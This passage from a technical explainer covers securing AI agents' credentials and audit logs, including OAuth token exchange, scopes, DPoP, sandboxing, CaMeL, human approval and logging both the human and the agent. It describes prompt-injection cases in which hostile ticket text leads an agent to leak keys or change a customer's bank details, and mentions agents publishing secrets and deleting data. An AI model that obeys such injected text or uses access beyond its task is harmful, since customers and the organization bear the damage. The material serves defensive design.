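| Script making 10 calls a second | 6,000 | 77,760,000 |
| Script that the service limits to 60 calls a minute | 600 | 7,776,000 |

The three-second figure is based on Zhu and colleagues' tests, in which the agent took about that long to handle a simple request. The other two rates are assumptions. A thief with a stolen token can call the service directly, without a language model. If each call returns 100 orders, the faster script can copy 600,000 orders before the token expires. If Dana's table holds 300,000, the script finishes in five minutes. In that case, the 90-day key would have given the thief little more from that table than orders placed later.

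Deleting data can be even faster, and the deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds. The ratio of 12,960 compares exposure times, so the reduction in harm may be much smaller. The limit of 60 calls a minute would help more against the copying, because the thief would get only 60,000 orders, a fifth of the table, but a rate limit doesn't help if one call can delete everything.

Applications that need access for longer often receive a *refresh token*, which they exchange for new access tokens. If the refresh token leaks too, a thief may be able to keep renewing access despite the ten-minute limit. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (July 2026 revision) tells authorization servers to replace refresh tokens regularly for public clients, which are applications that can't reliably protect a secret of their own, such as a program on a laptop.

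None of this stops an attacker who misuses the agent itself, since the harness always has a current token.

### Narrow scopes and named recipients

A narrow scope limits what an attacker can do with a stolen token or by misusing the agent. Zhu and colleagues applied their solver to the permissions that ChatGPT and Claude requested when users connected them to other services, and found six cases in which the product requested more than it needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connection requested permissions for 50 methods, although 32 would have supported its features. The interface only let users read email, but the permissions also covered changing and deleting it. The companies may have changed these settings since the paper appeared in December 2025.

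MCP's current rules encourage clients to start with few scopes and request more when a server refuses a call. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the client should add each new scope to those it has already requested, so that it keeps the access it still needs. This saves the user from approving the same scopes repeatedly, but a token that starts with few scopes can have many by the end of a long job.

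A token can also specify which service should accept it. If a token is meant for the MCP server in front of Dana's database, the server in front of her repository should refuse it, even if the signature is valid and the token hasn't expired. A thief who gets the token can then use it only at the database's server.

MCP now requires the client to specify which server it wants a token for, and the server to check that each token it receives was issued for that server. The client must name the server even though some authorization servers don't support this and may ignore the name.

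The same revision forbids an MCP server from passing a client's token on to another service. Suppose Sam's application sends a token to the repository's MCP server, which then needs to read a file from the repository itself. The server must act as an OAuth client and obtain a separate token from the authorization server that the repository trusts.

The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* gives several reasons for this rule. If the repository accepted the forwarded token, Sam's application could use it to call the repository directly and bypass any limits Dana had put in the MCP server. The repository's log might also attribute the request to the wrong program. And if several services accepted the same token, an attacker who broke into one could use the token at the others.

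The ban has gaps. Authorization is still optional in MCP. A server that runs on the user's computer and communicates with the client through standard input and output should take its credentials from the environment instead, where an agent with access to it may find them. A server can also obey the ban and still hold a second token that grants far too much access. The ban keeps the two credentials separate, but Dana has to limit what each one can access.

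### Proof that the sender holds a key

A thief can still use a short-lived token meant for a single service by presenting it to that service before it expires. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to tie tokens to their sender and detect replayed ones. The client creates a key pair and keeps the private key, and the authorization server ties the token to the public key. With each request, the client sends the token and a new statement signed with the private key. The service checks that the signature matches the key tied to the token.

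A thief who finds Dana's token in a log can't sign the next request without the private key. *DPoP (RFC 9449) explained* (2026), from WorkOS, which sells sign-in software, calls token theft "a non-event" under DPoP, but that description fits only some thefts. If the private key is in a file next to the token, an agent that can leak one can probably leak both. To prevent this, Dana would need to keep the key in a separate process or in hardware that doesn't let programs copy it.

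Even then, the agent can still make signed requests, including any that hostile text prompts. Yu and colleagues object to DPoP because it leaves the requester with authority it can use repeatedly.

NIST recommends DPoP to protect both people and software against token theft, but agent tools have not fully adopted it. MCP's July 2026 revision requires clients to send tokens in the ordinary bearer format and doesn't list DPoP among its standards.

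### Isolating the agent

A *sandbox* limits which files, programs and network addresses the software inside it can use. If Dana runs her coding agent in a container that holds only the invoicing repository, the agent can't open the SSH key in her home folder. If the container can connect only to the repository host, the agent can't send data to an unknown server. Even if the model misbehaves, the sandbox keeps some secrets out of its reach and blocks some routes for leaking data.

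The agent's tools need sandboxing too. MCP servers on a user's computer run with the same privileges as the application that starts them, so sandboxing only the agent may still let them read everything. MCP's guidance recommends starting these servers with minimal access to files and the network, and showing the user the exact command before the first run. Zhou and Zhang list research systems that enforce such limits from outside, including AgentBound, which confines MCP server processes, and ceLLMate, which intercepts the requests a browser agent sends.

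A sandbox can't block a route that the agent needs for its work. In the GitHub cases, the agents published secrets or private files on GitHub, and any sandbox for a GitHub agent would have to allow access to GitHub. Dana's support agent has to reply to customers, so an attacker who opens a ticket can receive whatever the agent puts in the reply.

### Following the data

*Information-flow control* restricts where particular data may go, with rules such as "payroll data must not go into a reply to a customer". A simple version labels each piece of data with its source and checks the labels before the agent sends anything. But once a model has read a payroll record and a ticket together, either may have influenced any word it writes. To be safe, the system must treat the whole output as payroll data, so the agent cannot answer the customer.

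*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, a system that uses two models to defend against prompt injection. The first reads only the user's request and writes a short program. The second extracts values from outside text but can't call tools. A separate interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks security rules before each tool call.

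Suppose Sam asks the agent to look up the order mentioned in a ticket and send the customer the correct total. The first model writes a program that extracts the order number, looks up the order and sends the total. The second model extracts the number from the ticket. If the ticket also contains an instruction to send a key, it may mislead the second model. But the program has no step that reads a key, and the second model can't add one or change which tools the agent calls.

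An attacker can still change a value. They could write another customer's order number in the ticket, and the program would look up that order and send them its total. Dana needs a further rule that the order must belong to the person who opened the ticket. She has to think of that rule herself, and CaMeL can enforce it only if the interpreter has the information to check it.

On AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks that includes prompt injections, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantees in force, while an undefended agent completed 84%. CaMeL therefore completed about one-twelfth fewer tasks. That reduction is reasonable for an agent that handles payroll, though perhaps not for one that only tags tickets.

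The loss could be larger in practice. Zhu and colleagues note that simulated applications in such tests usually offer no more than 20 tools, whereas the ten real applications they studied offered 32 to 247. The loss also depends on the task. CaMeL suits tasks whose steps the first model can write down before the data is read. The steps for finding a bug are hard to write in advance, because what the agent reads in one file determines which file it should open next.

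*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that researchers should judge least-privilege controls by the attacks they prevent and also by wrongful refusals, delays and the burden on users. The same standard makes sense for CaMeL. If a system blocked every attack by refusing every request, Dana's colleagues would go back to pasting their passwords into a less secure agent.

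### Asking a person

Dana could also have someone approve the agent's actions, which gives that person a chance to stop any action prompted by hostile text. All four conditions for a leak remain, so the agent may still read the hostile text and follow it.

Existing products ask the user for permission at different points. As Zhu and colleagues described them in December 2025, Claude asked before every call to a custom MCP server and showed the user the function and its arguments. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, asked only before riskier actions such as network access. For connections to services such as Gmail, ChatGPT and Claude asked once, when the user set them up. Developers who build their own agents may choose not to ask at all.

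Frequent permission requests cause *consent fatigue*, in which people approve requests without reading them. NIST compares this to an attack on sign-in systems in which a thief who has someone's password repeatedly sends approval requests to that person's phone until the person taps "yes" to make them stop. An agent that constantly asks permission can produce the same habit without an attacker, because users learn that clicking "allow" lets the work continue.

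Zhu and colleagues estimated how often MiniScope would interrupt users. They had a language model generate three months of typical Gmail requests, then simulated users with different attitudes to risk. Depending on the user, 18% to 60% of requests needed confirmation. A user who made 500 requests would see 90 to 300 prompts. If one of 300 prompts came from an attack, and the user read only one prompt in ten, the attack would have a 90% chance of getting through.

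The 18% to 60% range measures how often MiniScope would prompt the user, not how carefully a real person would read the prompts. Fewer prompts aren't necessarily safer. The simulated user who always chose "always allow" saw only the first few, because after that the agent had every permission it would request. Grouping similar calls is more promising. A simulated security-conscious user had to confirm about a quarter as often with MiniScope as with a system that required confirmation for each method separately.

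The person also has to see what they are really approving. If a compromised agent draws the approval screen, it can describe one operation and request another. SUDP therefore requires a device outside the agent's control to display every detail that affects what the operation can do. MCP addresses a related problem, in which a browser stores an earlier approval and skips the consent page for a different application. Where that could happen, the MCP server has to ask for consent separately for each application.

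Dana could ask for approval of a whole plan or of each step. Approving a plan takes one decision and lets the user see how the steps fit together. Reading a customer list and sending an email may each look harmless, but a plan that does both is worth questioning. A user who approves the two steps an hour apart might never connect them. NIST mentions approved "flight plans" as one way to reduce consent fatigue.

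The weakness of a plan is that the agent writes it before seeing the data. Dana can learn almost nothing from "Correct the invoicing code" about the line that will change. If her approval covers any edit to that file, a hostile ticket can influence the edit after she has approved the plan. If she approves each step instead, she can see the actual change, but she may already have clicked through approvals for forty file reads.

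SUDP offers a middle course when the details are known in advance. Dana can approve an ordered list of exact operations with one signature, and the custodian will carry out only those. This would work for paying five invoices but not for finding a bug, because nobody knows the exact operations until the agent has looked.

For Sam's request, it makes sense to combine the two. Sam approves a plan that lets the agent read the orders table, which he is allowed to read himself, and Dana approves one that lets it read the invoicing code. The agent then investigates without asking for further approval and prepares a correction. Dana reviews the exact lines to be changed and approves the edit, because Sam can't judge whether the code is right and has no authority to change it. If the agent finds a fault while Dana is asleep, it can save the proposed correction for her to review later.

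## How access tokens and logs can name both the human and the agent

At 9:12 one morning, Sam asks the support agent why the total on order 4417 is wrong, and the agent reads that order from the database. Sam may read the orders table himself, so the query is legitimate however the agent signs in. But the log entry depends on the credential the agent uses. Here are three invented entries for the same query:

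```
A  09:12:07  user=sam                       read  orders/4417  allowed
B  09:12:07  user=support-agent             read  orders/4417  allowed
C  09:12:07  user=sam  actor=support-agent  read  orders/4417  allowed
```

Impersonation produces entry A, the agent's own service account produces entry B, and delegation produces entry C. Suppose the customer later complains that a competitor knows the contents of the order, and an investigator opens the log.

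With entry A, the investigator would start by questioning Sam, who may not remember an order he never opened. The entry would look the same if Sam had run the query by hand or if a thief had used his token.

Entry B points to the agent, but every clerk on Sam's team uses that agent. If the harness keeps its own history, the investigator can compare its times with the entry's. That may not identify the clerk if three of them had conversations open at 9:12. The agent's overnight ticket sorting also appears under this account, with no clerk involved.

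Entry C leads the investigator to Sam and to the agent's records of his conversation. It doesn't show whether the agent opened the order because Sam asked about it or because of instructions in a hostile ticket. If `support-agent` refers to Dana's configuration rather than one running copy, the investigator still has to find out which copy made the query.

### Impersonation and delegation in a token

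The usual definitions of impersonation and delegation come from *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), an internet standard that Jones, Nadalin and colleagues wrote for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). An agent that impersonates a user is "indistinguishable" from that user within defined limits, whereas an agent acting by delegation keeps its own identity. The impersonation may be visible to some parts of the identity system, but the standard doesn't require this.

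Impersonation doesn't have to involve broad access. A server can issue an impersonation token that permits one query and expires in a minute, while a carelessly scoped delegation token might open every table Sam can read. The choice between impersonation and delegation affects what the database can record, while a token's scope limits the damage from misuse. Neither term applies to the overnight sorting, because the agent is acting for itself, and entry B records that accurately.

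### Exchanging one token for another

Suppose Sam has signed in to the chat page, and the harness holds a token for him. Under RFC 8693, the harness can exchange it for a token that leads to entry C:

1. *Identify the client.* The harness sends a request to the company's authorization server and proves its own identity, perhaps with a workload identity. If the server skipped this check, a thief with Sam's token could exchange it for others.
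2. *Present two tokens.* The subject token represents Sam, on whose behalf the harness is asking. The actor token represents the agent, which will use the new token.
3. *Describe the access.* The harness can specify the service it wants to call and the scope it needs, here reading the orders table.
4. *Apply the company's policy.* The server validates both tokens and decides whether this agent may act for Sam. Sam's token may contain a `may_act` claim, which identifies a party with permission to do so.
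5. *Issue the new token.* The harness receives it and presents it to the database.

Other programs can make the same exchange. For example, an MCP server can trade the token it received from Sam's application for one that the repository accepts, instead of forwarding the original.

Step 2 requires the subject token, but the actor token is optional. Without an actor token, the result can only be impersonation, so a developer who omits it gets entry A. This is an easy mistake because the standard's first worked example has no actor token. Even when the harness sends both tokens, the server decides whether the new token will identify both parties.

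A broad request can also give the harness more access than its developer expects. Jones and colleagues treat a request for two scopes at two services as a request for both scopes at each service. A harness that requests read and edit scopes for the database and the repository is therefore requesting four permissions, including permission to edit the database, which the invoice repair doesn't need. Making a separate token exchange for each service would avoid this.

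The exchange leaves Sam's original token valid and doesn't closely link it to the agent's new one. If Sam signs out and the company revokes his token, the agent's may keep working until it expires. A company can build a system that passes revocations on, but the standard doesn't provide one.

### A token with two identities

The new token is often a JSON Web Token, or JWT, a signed set of labelled values called claims. A simplified one for Sam's query might contain:

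```
{
  "iss": "https://login.company.example",
  "aud": "https://orders-db.company.example",
  "exp": 1796116800,
  "scope": "orders:read",
  "sub": "sam@company.example",
  "act": { "sub": "support-agent" }
}
```

The `iss` claim identifies the server that issued the token, and `aud` identifies the service that should accept it. The expiry time, `exp`, is given in seconds since the start of 1970, and here is 9:20 on 1 December 2026. The outer `sub`, short for subject, identifies Sam. The `act` claim, short for actor, describes the agent, and the `sub` inside it is the agent's identifier.

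The database can check the signature and copy both identifiers into its log. A service that can't read a token can query the authorization server, and the response may include the same `act` claim. But a database that logs only the outer `sub` will still produce entry A, even if the delegation token is correct, so Dana has to check the log format as well as the token.

South suggests writing these entries at the gateway that checks each request, since it has both identifiers. This is convenient if Dana's company has one gateway and forty services with different log formats, but it works only for requests that go through the gateway.

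Jones and colleagues advise servers to put only the necessary personal data in a token, so it may contain a pseudonym instead of Sam's email address. An outside company might then log the user as `u-7f31`, and its investigator would need help from Sam's company to learn who that is.

### Chains of agents

Dana now starts the invoice repair herself, and the support agent hands the edit to a coding agent. The coding agent exchanges the token it receives for one that the repository will accept. The authorization server can record the earlier step by placing one `act` claim inside another:

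```
{
  "aud": "https://code.company.example",
  "scope": "invoicing:edit",
  "sub": "dana@company.example",
  "act": {
    "sub": "coding-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "support-agent" }
  }
}
```

The outermost `act` identifies the current actor, the coding agent. Earlier actors are nested inside it, with the first one deepest. An investigator can read the token from the inside out to trace the work from the support agent to the coding agent, both of which represent Dana.

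RFC 8693 requires the repository to consider only the token's top-level claims and the current actor when it decides whether to allow the edit. Earlier actors in the chain are "informational only". Suppose Dana wants the repository to refuse any edit that passed through an agent that reads customers' tickets. The nested claim contains the information she needs, but a repository that follows the standard can't use it to decide. She could instead put a similar rule in the authorization server's policy for issuing tokens, which the standard leaves to each organization.

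Investigators also can't assume that a chain names every agent involved. In *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) observe that RFC 8693 allows nested actors but doesn't define common rules for preserving, extending, disclosing or validating the chain. One server might therefore keep every earlier actor while another keeps only the latest. Their draft proposes six profiles, some of which disclose the full chain and others only part of it. A company might have good reason to hide its internal agents from an outside supplier, but the supplier's log will then be less complete.

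The chain is empty if nobody exchanges a token, for example when a helper agent uses its parent's token. Karthik Rampalli presented this problem at an IETF meeting in July 2026. One participant asked how agents could share a credential if using it required a private key, and another suggested that existing OAuth protections could prevent the sharing. These protections help if each helper runs separately from its parent, but a helper that can read its parent's private key can use both the key and the token.

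### Narrowing access at each hand-off

The rule that no hand-off may widen access can be written as *P₀* ⊇ *P₁* ⊇ *P₂*, where *P₀* is the set of permissions Dana grants and *P₁* and *P₂* are the sets held by successive agents. In the invoice example, the coding agent needs only the two permissions for the invoicing code out of the three, so its token shouldn't give access to the database.

With token exchange, the coding agent goes back to the central authorization server for a narrower token. The server can check which agent is asking, refuse the request, and record the hand-off. RFC 8693 permits a narrower token but leaves the decision to the server's policy.

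This approach requires more token exchanges as the number of helpers grows. If the support agent starts 20 helpers, and each needs a separate token for three services, the server must handle 60 exchanges. Requesting one token per helper for all three services would cut the number to 20, but would also grant every requested scope at every service. If the server is down, no helper can start work without reusing its parent's token.

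*Macaroons* let an agent narrow a token offline. A macaroon carries a list of restrictions, called caveats, and a code that protects the list. The issuer starts with a secret key *K* and the macaroon's identifier, and extends the code each time someone adds a caveat:

- σ₀ = HMAC(*K*, *identifier*)
- σ₁ = HMAC(σ₀, *caveat 1*)
- σ₂ = HMAC(σ₁, *caveat 2*)

HMAC combines a key and a message into a short code, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from the code to the key. Suppose the support agent holds σ₁, and caveat 1 limits the agent to the invoicing repository. The support agent adds "before 9:30" as caveat 2, calculates σ₂, and gives the coding agent both caveats and σ₂. The coding agent can add more caveats, but it can't remove the time limit without σ₁. The repository uses *K* to recalculate the whole sequence and allows only requests that meet every caveat.

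Any service that checks a macaroon this way needs *K*, and with *K* it could also make new macaroons. *Biscuits* avoid this by using public-key signatures. The issuer signs the first block of the token, and each later holder can add a signed block with further restrictions. Services need only the issuer's public key to check the token, so they can't forge one. Biscuits also have a small logic language for writing rules, such as one that allows edits only to files in a particular folder.

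In both designs, the support agent can give tokens to 20 helpers without contacting the server, so an investigator will find no record of the hand-offs there. A caveat that reads "for coding-agent" is just text the support agent wrote, unless the repository separately checks who is presenting the token. Revoking tokens is also harder because the issuer doesn't know which copies exist. Services can consult a central list of revoked tokens, but that restores some dependence on a central server.

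Dana could combine the two. The support agent could go to the central server when it hands work to the coding agent, because the coding agent can change code and its name should appear in the log. The coding agent could then narrow its token offline for short-lived helpers that only read files.

Somebody still has to choose the limit that these methods enforce. Ibrahim and Li point out that a token's contents are fixed once the server issues it. If the coding agent finds that the fault is in a tax library, it has to request more access, which a token narrowed offline can't provide.

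### Drafts that extend the standard

Several proposals would make RFC 8693 more useful for agents. Most are Internet-Drafts, IETF working documents that anyone can submit and that expire after six months unless somebody updates or replaces them. A draft carries more weight once a working group adopts it, and still more once the group agrees it is ready for the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), which approves standards.

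*OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Senarath and Dissanayaka, 2025), the proposal closest to Sam's case, adds the agent to the consent process. The application's request includes a `requested_actor` parameter that identifies the agent, so Sam approves that agent and not merely the application that hosts it. The agent must then authenticate with an actor token before the server issues an access token. The draft expired in February 2026 without a working group adopting it. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) addresses similar problems by combining several OAuth extensions, including ones for evidence of consent and chains of agents.

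*Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) is much further along. It covers requests inside a company's systems, where one call may pass through a dozen internal services. The entry point exchanges the incoming access token for a signed token that lasts minutes or less. The signed token identifies the user or program behind the transaction in `sub` and the program that requested the token in `req_wl`. It can also hold details that must not change, such as Sam's order number. Each service passes the token on unmodified.

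The most useful claim for an investigator may be `txn`, a unique identifier for the transaction. If every service logs it, the investigator can search for it to find every log entry that came from Sam's request. The token doesn't change along the way, so it doesn't list the services or agents that handled it, and those names have to come from the logs. The token also works only within one trust domain, a group of systems under common security controls, so it can't be used when the request goes to an outside supplier.

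A program doing scheduled work can request a transaction token for itself, or it can impersonate a user whom it selects from information it holds. If Dana's agent impersonated a user for its overnight sorting, `sub` could identify a clerk who was asleep at the time. The `req_wl` claim would still identify the program that made the request, provided somebody had configured the logs to keep it.

*Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026), still an individual draft, proposes replacing the token each time work passes from one agent to another. The server updates a claim about the agents' context but keeps `sub` and `act` as they were when the transaction began. In RFC 8693, however, the outermost `act` identifies the current actor, so a log reader who expected that meaning could attribute a coding agent's edit to the support agent that started the chain.

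The *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) covers access between companies' applications. Suppose Sam signs in to both a chat application and an outside project tracker through his employer's identity provider. The chat application asks the identity provider for a grant that represents Sam and presents it to the tracker's authorization server, which issues its own access token. Sam doesn't have to approve the connection on a separate consent page, and his employer can control it centrally, whereas connections that users make directly between applications normally bypass the identity provider.

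This grant identifies Sam and the client application, but not necessarily the agent. A client may include an actor token in its request, but the draft doesn't define how the identity provider should process it. It also leaves the use of `act` to future extensions. Parecki and colleagues warn that the client's identity is no substitute for the actor's. If Sam's chat application hosts five agents, all five could appear in the tracker's log under the same client identifier.

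WIMSE, the IETF's working group on workload identity in multi-system environments, works on credentials that let a program prove which workload it is. An authorization server could use that proof to name the agent in the `act` claim, but the credentials don't identify Sam. The group has also adopted Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues' *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (2026), which combines existing standards for agents instead of inventing new protocols. At the IETF meeting in July, several participants supported adoption, while one objected that the draft conflated definitions. Another doubted that every agent is a workload, since some have only a client identifier and a secret.

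| Proposal | Status | How it identifies the agent |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth on behalf of users, by Senarath and Dissanayaka | Individual draft; expired February 2026 | In the consent request and the token |
| Transaction Tokens, by Tulshibagwale and colleagues | Working group agreed on the July 2026 revision; due to go to the IESG in December | Only if the agent requested the token or is its subject |
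| Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant, by Parecki and colleagues | Working group document; latest known revision May 2026 | Identifies the client application; `act` left to extensions |
| WIMSE workload credentials | In the working group's last call for comments in July 2026 | As a workload, without the user |
| WIMSE agent draft, by Kasselman and colleagues | Adopted by the working group by September 2026 | Through existing workload and OAuth standards |

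*OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains*, the specification that the Identity Assertion grant builds on, has advanced further than the grant itself. IETF's *OAuth Chaining/TxnTok Impl Status* (2026) reports that the IESG had approved the specification by June, leaving only final editing before publication.

Companies can already use RFC 8693, which is a finished standard, and Otsuka and colleagues found that OAuth handles delegation to a single agent well. In March 2026, the OpenID Foundation urged NIST to direct organizations towards transaction tokens and related standards, according to *OIDF responds to NIST on AI agent security* (2026). That makes sense for new internal systems, though a company that adopts a draft may have to change its software if the final version differs.

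### What cloud platforms record

The large cloud platforms can already log more than one identity, because ordinary programs also act through other accounts. On Amazon's cloud, a program can take on a role, which gives it temporary credentials with a set of permissions. When it does so, it can supply a *source identity*, which Amazon's audit log, CloudTrail, records with the calls that follow. If the harness supplies Sam's name, the log can show both Sam and the agent's role.

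The strength of that evidence depends on where the name came from. If the harness can supply any name, the log records only what the harness sent, and a bug in Dana's code could attribute one clerk's requests to another. The evidence is stronger if the company's sign-in system supplied the name after Sam authenticated.

Google Cloud's audit logs record the account that made a call. If another account impersonated a service account to make the call, the logs can also record the chain of accounts behind the service account. But if an agent starts from its own service account, that chain will not include a human, even if a person asked for the work. The person will appear only if their identity is part of the chain of credentials.

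In Microsoft's Copilot Studio, the identity recorded depends on how the agent is configured. An agent that uses its maker's connection appears to the connected service as the maker. Microsoft and Okta have also introduced identities specifically for agents. South found in October 2025 that such systems had limited ability to work together, so an agent clearly identified in one vendor's log may appear only as a client application in another's.

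### Where the second identity gets lost

Older services are a common problem. A service that accepts only an API key has nowhere to receive an `act` claim. South recommends a gateway that accepts a modern token and substitutes the key the old service expects. This lets the company check Sam and the agent before each call, but the old service's log will contain only the key:

```
gateway      09:12:07  user=sam  actor=support-agent  request=81c4
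old service  09:12:07  key=gateway-main               read  orders/4417
```

The investigator can match these entries by time if the gateway handled only one request that second, but if it handled 30, any of them could be the right one. If developers can still change the old service's software, the gateway should pass the request number along and the old service should log it. Otherwise, the gateway's log should also include the requested order, so that the investigator can match the entries by content.

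An MCP server can cause the same loss when it accepts a delegation token from Sam's application and then signs in to the repository with its own key. Dana needs the server to exchange the token, or at least to keep a log that she can match with the repository's.

Browser agents bypass these controls. They click buttons and fill in forms on ordinary web pages, usually in a browser where the user has already signed in. The website receives Sam's session cookie, the small piece of data that keeps him signed in, and treats each click as his. No token exchange takes place that could identify the agent. South calls for ways to authenticate agents to websites, but a website would have to support them and record the result. Until then, the best evidence is a history that the agent's own software keeps, and an investigator at another company may not be able to get it.

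Local agents have a similar problem, because the operating system and GitHub may both record the actions of a coding agent on Dana's laptop as hers. Running the agent under a separate operating-system account would fix the operating system's record, and giving it its own repository credential would fix GitHub's. She has to do both, because GitHub will still record entry A if the agent's separate account can read her saved token.

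## Whether to log an action to the agent, the launching human or both

A company that can record both Sam and the support agent still has to decide whether it should. Much of the public debate has taken place in comments to NIST. Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, counts more than 600 formal responses to the February concept paper by Booth and colleagues. Wallsten and Lam (2026), in *Securing AI Agent Systems*, review over 80 substantive comments on a separate NIST request about agent security. NIST has not settled the question, though NCCoE has published a summary of the responses to the concept paper.

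### The case for the human's name

The main argument for logging to the launching human is that somebody has to be responsible for what the agent does. The company can question Sam, retrain him or take away his access, and he has a reason to watch the agent if its mistakes appear under his name. The company can't hold an agent responsible in the same way, so if the log contained only agents' names, everyone involved could blame the software.

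Logging the human's name also suits the systems that companies already have. Persona (2026), which sells identity verification, observes that enterprise security practice assumes a person is present whenever a tool acts for them, and treats automated activity as suspicious. Some controls also compare people's names. For instance, a payment system may require one person to prepare a payment and another to approve it. If the system recorded only agents, Sam could start one agent to prepare a payment and a second to approve it, and the check would pass because the agents' names differ.

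Few people publicly defend logging an agent's actions only to the human, and Persona itself calls the old assumption outdated. Human-only logging mostly happens when an agent uses a person's credentials. The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026) gives two examples from the foundation's members, without naming the companies. Private equity firms let AI assistants use partners' credentials to examine possible acquisitions, and insurers have agents that decide claims while signed in as human adjusters. The insurers' logs wrongly show that a person decided the claim, which a regulator may well ask about.

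### The case for the agent's name

Logging an action to the agent records what sent the request, which security monitoring relies on. The OpenID Foundation notes that rate limits and anomaly detection assume each credential belongs to one actor with consistent habits. Suppose Sam opens about 60 orders a day and an agent opens another 3,000 under his name. A thief with his password could then open 500 more without attracting attention.

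Many companies want agents to have their own identities. Wallsten and Lam list Okta, Twilio, GoDaddy, Cloudflare and Ericsson among them, and note that several commenters are promoting their own designs as the foundation. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies, which have no product to sell, also advise developers to make each agent a distinct principal with its own keys or certificates.

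A log can still record people when agents have their own identities. SpruceID's *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026) comes fairly close to an agent-first position. SpruceID, which builds digital identity software, wants each agent to have a long-lived identity and short-lived permissions, and considers it needless overhead to involve a human in a new OAuth connection for every interaction. But it also wants the agent's identity to include a chain back to a responsible legal person. That person may be an organization, so an investigator who followed the chain might reach Dana's company without learning that Sam had started the task.

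### The case for both

The OpenID Foundation wants every audit entry an agent generates to include a verifiable link between the agent and the human or organization it acts for. The Better Identity Coalition, an industry group, asks for durable logs with "clear differentiation between human intent and agent execution", according to a summary by the Center for Cybersecurity Policy. Pindrop, a security vendor, proposes linking the human's authorization, the policy that limits the agent, and the agent's later actions.

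NIST's staff lean the same way. The concept paper by Booth and colleagues says, under separate headings, that logging should link actions to the non-human identity and that delegation controls should link the agent to a user. It also asks how to tie an agent's actions back to human authorization. In its August blog post, NIST says more definitely that agents need their own identifiers and credentials, bound to the identity of the user or system operating them.

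Recording both names takes more work. Dana's company may have forty services that each log a single `user` field, along with reports and alerts designed for that field to contain a person. According to Wallsten and Lam, several commenters consider logging standards for agents underdeveloped, so two vendors may fill in a second field differently.

Logging both names is still the best default for work that an agent does on a user's behalf, because neither can be reliably inferred from the other. If an old service has room for only one, the identifier of the running copy of the agent is usually the better choice. It shows that an agent was involved, which the user's name alone does not, and the harness can look up who started that copy if it keeps its history.

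### Four questions behind one field

"The human" can also mean several people. Suppose that at 10:40 Sam asks the support agent about an invoice, and the agent reads an order. Priya, the database administrator, had given the agent's account permission to read the orders table, and Dana owns the agent. A single `user` field merges four questions:

| Question | Answer here | What the investigator can do with it |
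|---|---|---|
| What executed the action? | One running copy of the support agent | Stop it and preserve its history |
| Who started the task? | Sam | Ask him what he requested |
| Who granted the access? | Priya | Have her review or withdraw the permission |
| Who answers for the result? | Dana | Have her repair the damage and correct the agent |

An investigator can answer the first two questions from entry C, which lists both Sam and the agent. But an investigator who treated Sam as "the responsible human" might blame him for access that Priya granted and faulty instructions that Dana wrote.

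The OpenID Foundation distinguishes five identities in an agent system: the software, the running instance, its behavioural configuration, the holder of the credential, and the subject on whose behalf it acts. These describe the software more precisely than the four questions do, but none of them is necessarily the person who answers for the result. Log entries needn't name the owner if the company keeps a dated record of who owned each agent, but each entry must be traceable to the person who owned the agent at the time.

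### A run at 2 a.m.

Dana scheduled an agent in March to sort tickets overnight. One night in December, the agent closes a ticket that it should have passed to a clerk. A log entry that reads `user=dana` suggests that she closed the ticket herself. An empty user field could mean either that no user was present or that the software lost the name.

A sufficient record would show that a schedule started the run. It would also show which copy ran, who last changed the schedule and when, the standing permission to close tickets, and who the owner was that night. If Dana had moved to another department in June, the owner would not be the person who set the schedule, and the investigator would probably need to talk to both.

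### A shared channel

In a team's chat channel, an accountant asks the agent to list customers with overdue payments. Sam adds, "and email them". The agent sends 80 emails, some to customers who had agreed on a later payment date. The accountant started the task, but Sam's message led to the emails. A log entry under the channel's name would identify neither of them.

According to the OpenID Foundation, current frameworks also have no way to represent whose permissions apply. The company therefore has to choose a rule, and the log has to show how the system applied it.

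When an agent works in a shared channel, the record should include the messages it acted on, who wrote them, and whose permissions the system checked before each tool call. It should also list who could read the agent's replies. If the agent posted payroll figures in the channel, the company would need that list to work out who had seen them.

### A chain of agents

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a case in which several agents jointly approve payments or update records, and the result is wrong. Planning, retrieval and execution agents each make part of the decision, and their logs are fragmented, so it is hard to determine which part failed.

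A complete list of the agents may not show what went wrong. Suppose the support agent misreads a ticket and tells the coding agent to round tax up on every invoice, which the coding agent does without error. A token with nested `act` claims would correctly name both agents, but it would not show the mistake, which is in the support agent's message to the coding agent.

The log therefore needs the text of each hand-off and a task number shared by every agent and service. It should also show which agent started which helper, when, and with what permissions. The OpenID Foundation wants systems to log every time they issue, exchange or narrow a token, and every time one expires, as well as the final decision at the service that receives the request. It warns that short-lived permissions reduce an agent's standing access but make investigations harder without these records.

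### An action that a stranger's text caused

While Sam is asking about an invoice, malicious instructions in a ticket cause the agent to change another customer's bank details. All four questions have correct answers, since the agent executed the change, Sam started the task, Priya granted the access and Dana owns the agent, but none of those answers identifies the attacker who wrote the ticket.

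Dana's company might not classify this as a security incident. Wallsten and Lam report that Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST that existing US definitions of an incident don't fit cases where an authorized agent causes harm.

Booth and colleagues propose tracking the origin of user prompts and other inputs. In this case, a sufficient record would list every piece of outside text the model read before requesting the change, with its source, the account that submitted it and the time of submission. The investigator could then find the ticket and the account that submitted it, although the attacker may have opened that account under a false name.

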